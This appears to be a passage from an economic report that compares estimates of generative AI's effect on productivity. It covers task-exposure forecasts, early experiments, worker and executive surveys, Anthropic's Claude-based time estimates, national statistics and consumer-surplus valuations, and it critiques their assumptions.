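The estimates differ most on how much of the economy's work AI can do. Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could greatly reduce the time the work takes. Gmyrek and colleagues, who also studied tasks, found 18.5% for rich countries. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require and found that AI could affect about 60% of work in the United States and 68% in the United Kingdom. These figures aren't weighted by GDP, though Aghion and Bunel expect that weighting would change little. A bigger problem is that AI can have an ability a job requires, such as understanding written text, and still be unable to do much of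 the job.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job in which AI could do 45% of the activities therefore doesn't count as exposed.

Both forecasts rely on Svanberg and colleagues (2024) for the share of tasks where AI pays. That study looked at computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images, because it had the best data on costs. It found that at current prices US firms would find AI worthwhile in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu used this figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel objected that this assumes AI will get no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues projected that the share would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by around 22% a year, as the cost of computing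 has, and about 80% if they fell by half every year.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on this input. Bontadini and colleagues found AI's price falling by more than 22% a year, as did Korinek and McKelvey. But a firm also has to pay to connect the model to its own systems and train its staff, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

If a forecaster keeps Acemoglu's 20% for the tasks AI can do and takes the other three inputs from Aghion and Bunel, the formula gives 2.3% over ten years, or a little over 0.2 points a year. This is close to the bottom of the range in *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper that adds likely adoption rates and a model of how industries buy from one another. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

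Aghion and Bunel also calculated the result with the lowest and then the highest value they considered plausible for each input. This gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with the lower end about the same as Acemoglu's forecast. They present this wide range as a sign of how uncertain such forecasts are.

### The early experiments

The savings of 27% and 40% come from three early studies. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed a US company as it gradually gave its customer-support staff a tool that suggested replies in online chats. Aghion and Bunel read the study as showing that the productivity of staff with the tool rose by 14% in the first month and settled at about 25% after three months. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing jobs, such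 as press releases, and those allowed to use ChatGPT took 40% less time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, took 55.8% less time.

Acemoglu left out the coding experiment because its task was too narrow, and averaged the other two results, 14% for customer support and 40%, to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel included the coding experiment and replaced the 14% with a later figure of 25%, which raises the average to 40%. Both averages mix two units, since the customer support figures are extra work done per hour and the others are time saved. Converting everything to time saved changes the averages only slightly, to 26% and 39%.

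The tools in all three studies ran on models from 2022 or earlier, which vendors have since replaced several times. A forecast for the 2030s that uses these figures assumes that AI will never save more time on a task than it did then. However, Acemoglu thought that even the 0.66% could be too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs. Much other work depends heavily on context and is harder to judge. AI has less to learn from in such work, so Acemoglu expected smaller savings there.

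*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the old figures with results from newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It projects the gains from still larger models, uses the level expected in five years as the average for the decade, and estimates that AI will make workers 175% more productive on the tasks it can do. From this it forecasts a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

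Better models alone can't explain a figure as large as 20%. Someone who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same task, and putting a 64% saving into Acemoglu's formula, with his other inputs unchanged, gives 1.6%. Even treating the 175% as a cost saving, though no cost can fall by more than 100%, would give only 4.3%. Getting to 20% also requires assuming that firms use AI for much more of their work.

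### Asking workers how much time they save

Survey researchers can ask people how much time AI saves them now, whereas forecasters have to guess how widely people will use it. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) surveyed a representative sample of US workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. They asked those who had used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it.

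In November 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours on average, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming put these answers into a standard model of production and estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1%. With data from August 2025, their estimate rose to 1.3%.

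These figures are totals since the arrival of generative AI, not yearly rates. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is equivalent to a labour productivity gain of about 1.2%. If the workers' answers are accurate and they used the saved time productively, the United States had gained in less than three years about what Acemoglu expected in ten.

Unlike the experiments, the survey covers every tool people use and every task they use it for. Because the question covers whole weeks, a careful respondent would also allow for the time spent checking AI's work and correcting its mistakes. But workers have to estimate what their week would have been like without AI, and they may misjudge it. The question also fixes the amount of work, so it leaves out anything people did only because AI made it quick, such as drawing a chart they would otherwise have skipped.

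### Estimating time from chat records

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) uses records of what people did with AI rather than workers' memories. Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude, ran the study and used Claude to make the time estimates, so the company was evaluating its product with that same product. Outsiders can judge the instructions given to Claude, which the report includes, but they can't read the private conversations it based the estimates on.

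Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations from the Claude website. For each one, they asked Claude how many hours a competent professional with the necessary skills and background information would need to do the work. They then asked it how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read, type and review. Next they matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and took the median time for each task.

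By these estimates, the average piece of work would have taken a professional about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, but about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, users took 11 minutes to develop teaching materials that Claude estimated would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

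#### From tasks to the whole economy

To estimate the effect on the economy, Tamkin and McCrory needed to know how much each task matters. They had Claude estimate how people in each occupation divide their time, for example that programmers spend 23% of it writing and maintaining code. They then weighted each occupation by its share of all US wages. For tasks that did not appear in the sample, they assumed no gain:

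gain in labour productivity = the sum, over all tasks, of (task's share of the occupation's time × occupation's share of all wages) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

The time savings add up to a gain of about 18% in labour productivity. Spread over ten years, this is 1.8 percentage points a year, which corresponds to about 1.1 points a year of total factor productivity growth. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so the gain would roughly double that rate. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, and restaurants, construction and retail account for very little.

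An 80% saving makes a task five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of five is 1.6. The total gain of 18%, divided by 1.6, implies that the sampled tasks make up about 11% of the country's paid work. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI changes 4.6% of the work and saves 27% on it. Anthropic's estimate is higher partly because it covers more than twice as much work, but mainly because its gain on each task is about six times as large.

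Tamkin and McCrory state that the 1.8 points are not a prediction. The calculation assumes that the whole economy will adopt AI within ten years and use it every time one of these tasks comes up, which is optimistic. It also assumes that models will not improve, which is pessimistic.

#### How good are Claude's estimates?

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates by changing the wording of the question on 1,800 conversations. One version asked about a "skilled professional" and another about an "employee with appropriate skills". The answers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but they could share the same errors.

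The more useful test compared Claude's time estimates for 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects with the times the developers had recorded. Claude saw only the title and description of each task. Its ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.50 for the estimates of the developers, who knew the code. The gap was wider on a measure that also reflects how far apart the times are, with 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and it tended to overestimate overall.

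This test covers only one kind of work and only the time a person would take without AI. The saving also depends on how long the user spent with AI, and Tamkin and McCrory had no real-world data to check that. Claude estimates it from the messages, which don't show what the user does afterwards. If an accountant spends half an hour checking the figures in an answer that took five minutes to get, Claude has to guess that the half hour happened. The same problem arises when a user continues the work in another conversation or program.

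Users are also likely to bring Claude the jobs it does well. If tax preparers ask it to explain the rules on home offices but not to sort a client's receipts, the saving on the first task overstates what AI could save on tax work in general. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials had mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some had found AI made people slower. The trials' older models may explain part of the difference, and so may the time spent outside the chat.

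### Failed tasks and bottlenecks

Two months later, Anthropic revised the estimate using a new sample of a million conversations and records from its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) again started from 1.8 points a year. But that figure was calculated as if every task succeeded, and Claude often fails. By its own assessment, Claude succeeded in about 70% of the simplest conversations on the website and 66% of those at college level. In the API data, it succeeded in around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more.

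Appel and colleagues multiplied the gain on each task by its success rate. This cut the estimate to 1.2 percentage points a year for the website and 1.0 for the API.

The correction may be too small, because it assumes that a failed attempt wastes none of the user's time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, and Claude succeeds two times out of three. A user who starts again by hand after each failure spends 12 minutes with Claude every time and another hour in one case out of three, or 32 minutes on average. That saves 47% of the time, while the corrected formula gives about 66%. If every task were like this, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7. Less time is lost when a failed answer is still partly useful, or when the user notices the failure quickly.

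Success rates may improve as people learn to use the tool. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. Some of this difference may be due to selection, since people who often get poor responses are more likely to stop using Claude.

The other correction accounts for tasks that AI doesn't speed up. A teacher may plan lessons faster but still spends the same hours in the classroom. Appel and colleagues treated each job as a mix of tasks and varied the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which here measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

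Suppose a worker spends half the week on tasks that AI makes five times as fast and half on tasks it doesn't affect. If σ is 0.5, the worker becomes 1.67 times as productive under their formula, which matches the time saved on an unchanged mix of work, where a 40-hour week shrinks to 24 hours. If σ is 1, the worker becomes 2.24 times as productive, because the formula assumes that the worker still spends half the week on the faster tasks and does five times as many of them, and that the extra ones are useful.

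The 1.8 points come from setting σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9, and after the correction for failures it is 0.8 for the website and 0.6 for the API. With σ at 1.5, so that workers can specialise in whatever AI does best, the estimate without the correction rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. A lower value seems more realistic for most jobs, since a tax preparer who can write letters to clients five times as fast doesn't need to send five times as many.

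Rare tasks affect the result even more. A sample of a million conversations contains many tasks that a smaller sample would miss, and the method treats even 15 conversations about a task as evidence that AI could speed it up everywhere in the country. If Appel and colleagues had included all such tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. They counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the agreement between the two reports does not independently support the figure.

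### A smaller gain per task

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues including McCrory, uses a much lower figure for the time AI saves. It sets the current gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, about a quarter of the 1.6 from Claude's estimates. At these values, AI cuts the cost of a task by 26% to 36%, rather than 80%. The lower figures are based on field trials and on results from firms that are advanced users of AI.

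They estimated from people's use of Claude at work that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. They also assumed that people used AI 10% of the times they did one of these tasks. In the Census Bureau's survey in late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% if larger firms count for more, but most used it for only a few tasks. Multiplying the 14% by the 10% means that AI was involved in 1.4% of the country's work, which implies that it has raised labour productivity by about 0.4% to 0.6% so far.

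The workers' answers from August 2025 imply two to three times as much. Workers may overrate the tool, which would explain some of the difference. The 14% may also be too low, because it leaves out rarely used tasks and counts AI's help as half when a person still does part of the work. The 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and doubling it would close most of the gap.

From this starting point, Korinek and colleagues constructed three scenarios for 2030. They don't say how likely each one is.

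| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | How often people use it for them | Cost saved each time | Gain in total factor productivity | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | 32.4% higher |

GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in the computers that take over the automated work. The simple formula approximates the full model well even in the extreme scenario, where the formula gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the inputs. The product of the first two inputs alone is 7.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

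Unlike the original formula, the model also includes AI's effect on invention. By 2030 this effect adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take years to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues consider this estimate a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

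They also asked 10,980 US adults how AI would change work by 2030. The median respondent expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, close to the substantial scenario. But around 30% expected it to save no time, and 49% expected it to save at least half.

Estimating time savings from chat records is also getting harder. In a mid-2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic reported that a growing share of Claude's work is long tasks it carries out on its own, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use it. When people write a blog post, the median conversation has 13 rounds of messages in the ordinary chat but only one user instruction in Claude Code, a tool to which users delegate whole jobs. Comparing the user's few minutes with the hours a professional would need gives a saving close to 100% for almost any job, whether or not the result was any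 good.

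## Looking for AI in firms' results and national statistics

Estimates of saved time count an hour as a gain as soon as a worker no longer needs it for a task. Some economists count a gain only when it appears in recorded output, because wages and taxes can be paid only out of output. If the tax firm's staff save 4,800 hours but the same people still prepare 50,000 returns at $300 each, the firm has no extra money for raises and the government has no extra income to tax.

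Another advantage of recorded output is that customers have paid for it. But the records leave out some gains in quality, such as when the tax firm prepares better returns for the same price, and they can't show whether a gain came from AI.

### What executives report

Senior executives see a firm's sales and payroll, so they can judge whether AI has changed its results, not just how long a task takes. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The fieldwork ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI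 to raise productivity by 1.4% in total, increasing output by 0.8% and reducing employment by 0.7%.

A successor survey in summer 2026 reached nearly 9,000 executives and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. By then 78% of firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, or 0.6% in total. They expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three, or another 1.8% by 2029. The expected gain had risen from 1.4% to 1.8% in about half a year, though some of the change may come from the new countries.

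The 0.6% is at the top of the 0.4% to 0.6% range that Korinek and colleagues calculated from people's use of AI, and less than half of the 1.3% implied by US workers' own estimates of the time they saved. Individual firms' gains can differ widely from this average. If only one firm in ten had gained anything, as in the winter survey, those firms would have gained about 2% a year.

Jason Furman describes a similar split in an interview reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He estimated that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, while most have not yet adopted it on any scale. A third group has become less productive for now because they hired people to explore AI and have nothing to sell from it yet.

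US firms in the summer survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 billion in all, with just 2% of firms accounting for more than half of the total. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that the median small firm planned to spend only $357 per employee in 2026 and the median firm with 500 or more workers $258, so the tax firm's $360 is fairly typical.

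The $300 billion is about 1% of US GDP, so a year's spending is larger than a 0.6% gain in output. The comparison is rough, because the 0.6% covers seven countries and firms expect much of what they buy now to pay off later. Still, it suggests that AI has not yet earned back its cost for the average buyer, unless executives underestimate the gain.

### Reported and implied gains

Baslandze and colleagues also checked whether executives' views of AI fit what they reported about sales and staff. Near the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 US finance executives. One question asked how much AI had changed output per worker. Others asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and from those answers the researchers calculated the productivity gain themselves:

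implied productivity growth = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

Large firms expected AI to raise their revenue by 1.83% in 2026 and cut their employment by 0.70%, on average, which implies about 2.5% more revenue per worker. Across all firms, implied productivity growth was 0.6% for 2025 and an expected 1.8% for 2026, with the largest gains in finance and in services that need highly skilled staff.

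The executives' direct answers were higher. They said AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones, and they expected a gain of about 3% at both in 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably comes from delay and from quality improvements that don't yet show in revenue. Staff may already work faster on some tasks while spending a lot of time on learning and experiments that will raise sales only later. The researchers note as evidence that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied for 2026 in all four sectors they studied. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives in the same survey. Executives who believe AI has already helped will tend to expect more sales from it, whether or not those sales arrive.

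Other explanations also fit the answers. The time saved may never benefit customers. Executives may overrate a tool they chose to buy, and Baslandze and colleagues list optimism among the limits of their data.

Falling prices would have the same effect. Suppose the tax firm cuts its staff by 2.5%, prepares the same number of returns and passes its whole $204,000 saving on to its clients. Sales fall by 1.4%, so the formula gives a gain of only 1.1%. But each remaining worker prepares about 2.6% more returns, so an executive who reported a 2.6% gain would be right.

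The form of the questions may also contribute to the gap. Executives chose from ranges such as "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", which the researchers counted as 3%, and "little to no change", which they counted as zero. A firm whose output per worker rose by 1.5% and whose sales rose by 0.8% would be recorded as 3% and 0%. The average of 0.6% could also come from one firm in five choosing the lowest positive range while the rest chose no change. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gap remained when they converted the ranges to numbers in other ways, so the use of ranges is unlikely to explain all of it.

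#### What the implied gains consist of

Implied gains are gains in revenue, which includes what a firm pays its suppliers and any increase in its prices. They were largest at firms that invested in AI to develop products or reach customers. In 2025, among firms that invested in AI, those that rated either aim as very important had implied growth about 0.8 points higher than other firms in the same sector. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs showed no reliable difference.

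Finance chiefs' survey answers are harder to add up into a national figure because a firm can gain at a rival's expense. If a firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, its finance chief can truthfully report a gain from AI, while the rival's finance chief might blame the economy and report no effect from AI. The survey average would then be positive even though national output had not changed.

Baslandze and colleagues also estimate that only about 15% of implied growth came from capital deepening, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions. In the 1990s, when companies bought their own computers and software, capital deepening and total factor productivity contributed about equally to labour productivity growth.

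### What companies tell investors

Listed companies discuss their results with investors on quarterly earnings calls. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) uses about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 US companies, covering 2000 to 2025. The researchers extracted every sentence containing words such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences before and after it. They then had an open-source language model discard irrelevant sentences, which left about 911,000, and record whether the speaker mentioned AI, whether productivity was rising, and whether the change was in the past, present or future.

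Almost none of these sentences mentioned AI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but about 15% did by the end of 2025. Around 95% of the sentences about AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of the others. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025, so two more years of use had not made companies more likely to describe gains they already had.

The sentences about AI were also more positive: 95% described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others. That is weak evidence, because executives want investors to approve of their plans. But the same motive makes the lack of present gains more informative, since a company that had already gained from AI would want its shareholders to know. The language model will have misread some sentences, but this would explain the difference only if it misread those about AI in a particular direction. The transcripts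 stop at the end of 2025, before the latest tools.

### The national figures

US labour productivity, measured as output per hour in nonfarm businesses, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947.

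Productivity growth varied across the economy. Over the same year, productivity rose by 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

#### Working harder or working better

Total factor productivity leaves out the effect of extra equipment, but it still rises when firms work the same people and machines harder. The tax firm's staff may prepare twice as many returns a day in the filing season as in August, without better methods. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series estimates such changes in *utilisation* and subtracts them. The table gives quarterly growth at an annual rate, as published in August 2026.

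| US business sector | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% |
| Total factor productivity | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

Total factor productivity rose by 1.1% over the four quarters, but people and machines were also working harder. Adjusted for that, it fell by 0.42%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reached a similar result for 2026 and told Yicai that there had been no AI miracle.

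The adjusted series is what remains after researchers subtract several estimates, each with its own errors, so its fall doesn't mean that firms have become worse at what they do. A new data centre also counts as capital before it has many customers, which lowers total factor productivity for a while. The effort firms put into reorganising around a new tool lowers it too, because the accounts don't record most of that effort as investment. The series shows no sign of a broad gain from AI so far, but it can't rule out a small one.

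#### Industries that use AI most

If AI raises productivity, the industries that use AI most should have faster productivity growth than the others. Soto and colleagues sorted US industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. The top group included information, finance, and professional and business services, while the bottom group included construction, utilities and transportation. Labour productivity has grown faster in the top group, but it also did before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened since.

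*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) measures AI use by firms' actual adoption and compares each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution between 2006 and 2019. Adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more in the later period, and their contribution rose more than any other industry's.

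The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in information, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy. The rise was also well above the sector's own average of 7.68% a year since 2010.

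That leaves about 6 points of unusual growth. The sector employs 1.8% of US workers but produces a larger share of GDP. If that share is about 5%, the unusual growth added around 0.3 points to economy-wide growth.

The figure is hard to interpret because this sector both uses AI and sells it. Its programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so they may well be producing more. But the sector also includes companies that rent out computing power, and a new data centre adds a lot of output and few jobs, so it would raise output per worker even if no customer got any useful work out of it. The figure is also per worker, not per hour. It supports the view that AI has raised output in the industry that supplies it, but it is much weaker evidence about tax firms and hospitals.

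### Other explanations for faster growth

Li estimated that labour productivity in the business sector grew 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, compared with 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2022. More capital per worker and higher utilisation contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation, contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5. The contribution of the workforce's skills and experience is what remains after subtracting these from the totals, so the last two figures in the second row below are approximate.

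| Points a year | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker and utilisation | about 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| Skills and experience of the workforce | about 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |

Better ways of working, with or without AI, would appear mainly in total factor productivity, which accounts for only a fifth of the increase, or 0.2 points a year. Executives credit AI with the same amount, but the match may well be a coincidence, since rounding alone could change the figure a good deal.

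Capital per worker partly overlaps with AI as an explanation, because some of the new capital is AI data centres. But that part of the growth comes from building and renting out AI capacity, not from using it.

A change in the make-up of the workforce can raise average productivity even if no one works any better. Suppose that, out of 100 workers, 90 produce $80 an hour and 10 produce $30, for an average of $75. If two of the lower-paid workers leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to about $75.92, a gain of 1.2%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* suggests tighter immigration and fewer temporary jobs as reasons for such a change. AI could also cause some of it. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms using AI have hired fewer young workers, which would leave them with a more experienced staff.

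The timing of the pick-up supports Carollo and colleagues' view that most of it predates generative AI. Li's period of faster growth starts in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have changed how they worked because of it. In their November 2026 staff paper, Carollo and colleagues also find that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far, but they expect large and lasting effects later and think most of the transition is still to come. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not include the strong third quarter.

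#### Economists who see AI in the figures

US productivity was first estimated to have grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, after 4.1% in the second. Capital Economics, a consultancy, took a different view of this strong quarter, concluding that the AI boom was bringing lasting benefits well beyond the value of investment in data centres. Productivity had grown 1.9% over the year, by its reckoning about twice the US average in the decade before the pandemic, and well ahead of other rich countries.

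Ma (2026) also reported an argument by Stephen Brown, one of the firm's economists. Output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment in the sector fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts probably reflected overhiring during the pandemic, but noted that the cuts continued as the industry boomed. Brown concluded that "AI is making a large contribution to productivity growth".

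The comparison with other countries is useful because they have the same chatbots but invest less in data centres, but that difference in investment also means it can't distinguish using AI from building it. Brown's argument also shares the information sector's problem, because companies that sell AI can grow without adding staff while their customers gain little. The San Francisco Fed's figures show that labour productivity slowed in the two quarters after the 2025 surge before picking up again.

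Furman's position is between the two. In July 2026 he credited AI with about 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth in total since 2019, and said it was not necessarily the main reason for the faster growth. This is close to the executives' 0.6%.

### Why a few tenths of a point are hard to see

If the executives are right, AI adds 0.2 points a year. The quarterly growth rates of labour productivity in the San Francisco Fed's table range from 0.08% to 4.55%, and they typically differ from their average by about 2 points, ten times the effect of AI.

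Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise, but slowly. If the noise in each quarter is independent of the others, the typical error in the average is 2 points divided by the square root of the number of quarters. After three years, or 12 quarters, it is still about 0.6 points. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect stands out when it is at least twice the typical error, which gives:

quarters needed ≈ (2 × 2 ÷ effect in percentage points)²

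| Effect on annual growth | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 400 | 100 |
| 0.3 points | 178 | 44 |
| 0.6 points | 44 | 11 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 |

These figures are only a rough guide to size. Some of the noise cancels out faster than the formula assumes, because an overestimate of output in one quarter usually lowers measured growth in the next. But the table also assumes that researchers know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and they don't. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 0.8 points a year faster than it did between 2007 and 2019, but only 0.1 points faster than its average since 1947. The choice of comparison period changes the estimate by 0.7 points, more than three times the effect the executives report.

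Statisticians also revise their figures as more data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from November 2026, gave the first estimate of growth in the year to the third quarter. A month later the agency raised that estimate to 2.4%, and raised the annualized growth rate for the quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%. That 1.3-point revision raises the level of productivity by about 0.3%, half of what the executives think AI has added in three years.

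The agency also revises older figures. When it first published data for the third quarter of 2025, productivity had grown by an average of 2.0% a year since the end of 2019, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research centre. Twelve months later the average was 2.3%. Growth in the latest four quarters could have raised it only to about 2.1%, so most of the increase came from revisions to earlier years. Those revisions added roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is again about the size of AI's estimated effect.

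A single release can support opposite headlines even without revisions. Fleming reported in *Q1 2026* that productivity in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.9% higher than a year before, the strongest annual figure for some time, but had grown at a rate of only 0.8% in the quarter. The annual figure still included the surge of mid-2025.

A small effect can therefore exist without showing up in the national figures, and one strong quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect. Larger effects would be easier to see. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which by the formula would be detectable in about four years. Li's figures already show a rise of that size over 13 quarters, but that period is slightly too short to be sure the faster growth will last, whatever its cause.

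The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. Its statistical model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation. The adjusted measure then fell in both of the next two quarters.

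The researchers also reran the model with data only up to 1997, during the computer boom. The probabilities were rising but again inconclusive, even though the period of fast growth that lasted until 2004 had already begun. The result from labour productivity was again the more optimistic one.

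## Counting the value that GDP leaves out

Even perfectly accurate output figures would miss some of what people get from AI. When a student uses a free chatbot to understand an algebra lesson, there is no sale for statisticians to record. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users were paying for its standard subscription in May 2025. The national accounts show nothing under household consumption for the rest.

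GDP can miss AI's value in two ways. It leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what AI is worth to users and what they pay for it, which may be large. It can also leave out work that AI does for users, either because they used to buy that work and no longer do, or because nobody would ever have paid for it.

### What people would accept to give up AI

For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 US adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person got a single offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and could only accept or refuse it.

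A person's *willingness to accept* is the smallest payment they would take to give up a product. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that this amount already equals the consumer surplus, because someone who gives up a paid chatbot also saves the subscription fee.

One answer per person says little about that person, but the share who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers, which can be written as:

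share of users who accept a payment of p = 1 ÷ (1 + (m ÷ p)^β)

Here m is the median, the payment that half of users would accept, and β measures how quickly the share who refuse falls as the payment rises. To get the mean, the researchers added up that share at every amount from $0 to $500. They then multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months.

In July 2025 the average value per user was $98 a month, and the total for 99 million users was $116 billion a year. By March 2026 the average had risen to $124.50 and the number of users to 115 million, for a total of $172 billion a year. The Stanford lab's latest figure, for July 2026, is $183 billion. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

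### How a few high answers carry the total

The typical user values AI at much less than $124.50. In March 2026 the median was $11.40, so half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. Multiplying $11.40 by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published total.

The $16 billion shows how much the total depends on people who value AI highly. It is not a rival estimate, because a total has to include them. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and nobody knows what payment they would have accepted. If the calculation counts each of them at $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50, or nearly half.

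The total depends heavily on the $500 limit. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.4, and a curve that flat has no finite mean, so the total keeps growing as the limit rises. The second and fourth rows of the table use the same curve with other limits.

| Value per user | Dollars a month | Total for 115 million users, a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.40 | $16 billion |
| Mean, counting nobody above $200 | about $64 | about $90 billion |
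| Mean, counting nobody above $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Mean, counting nobody above $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

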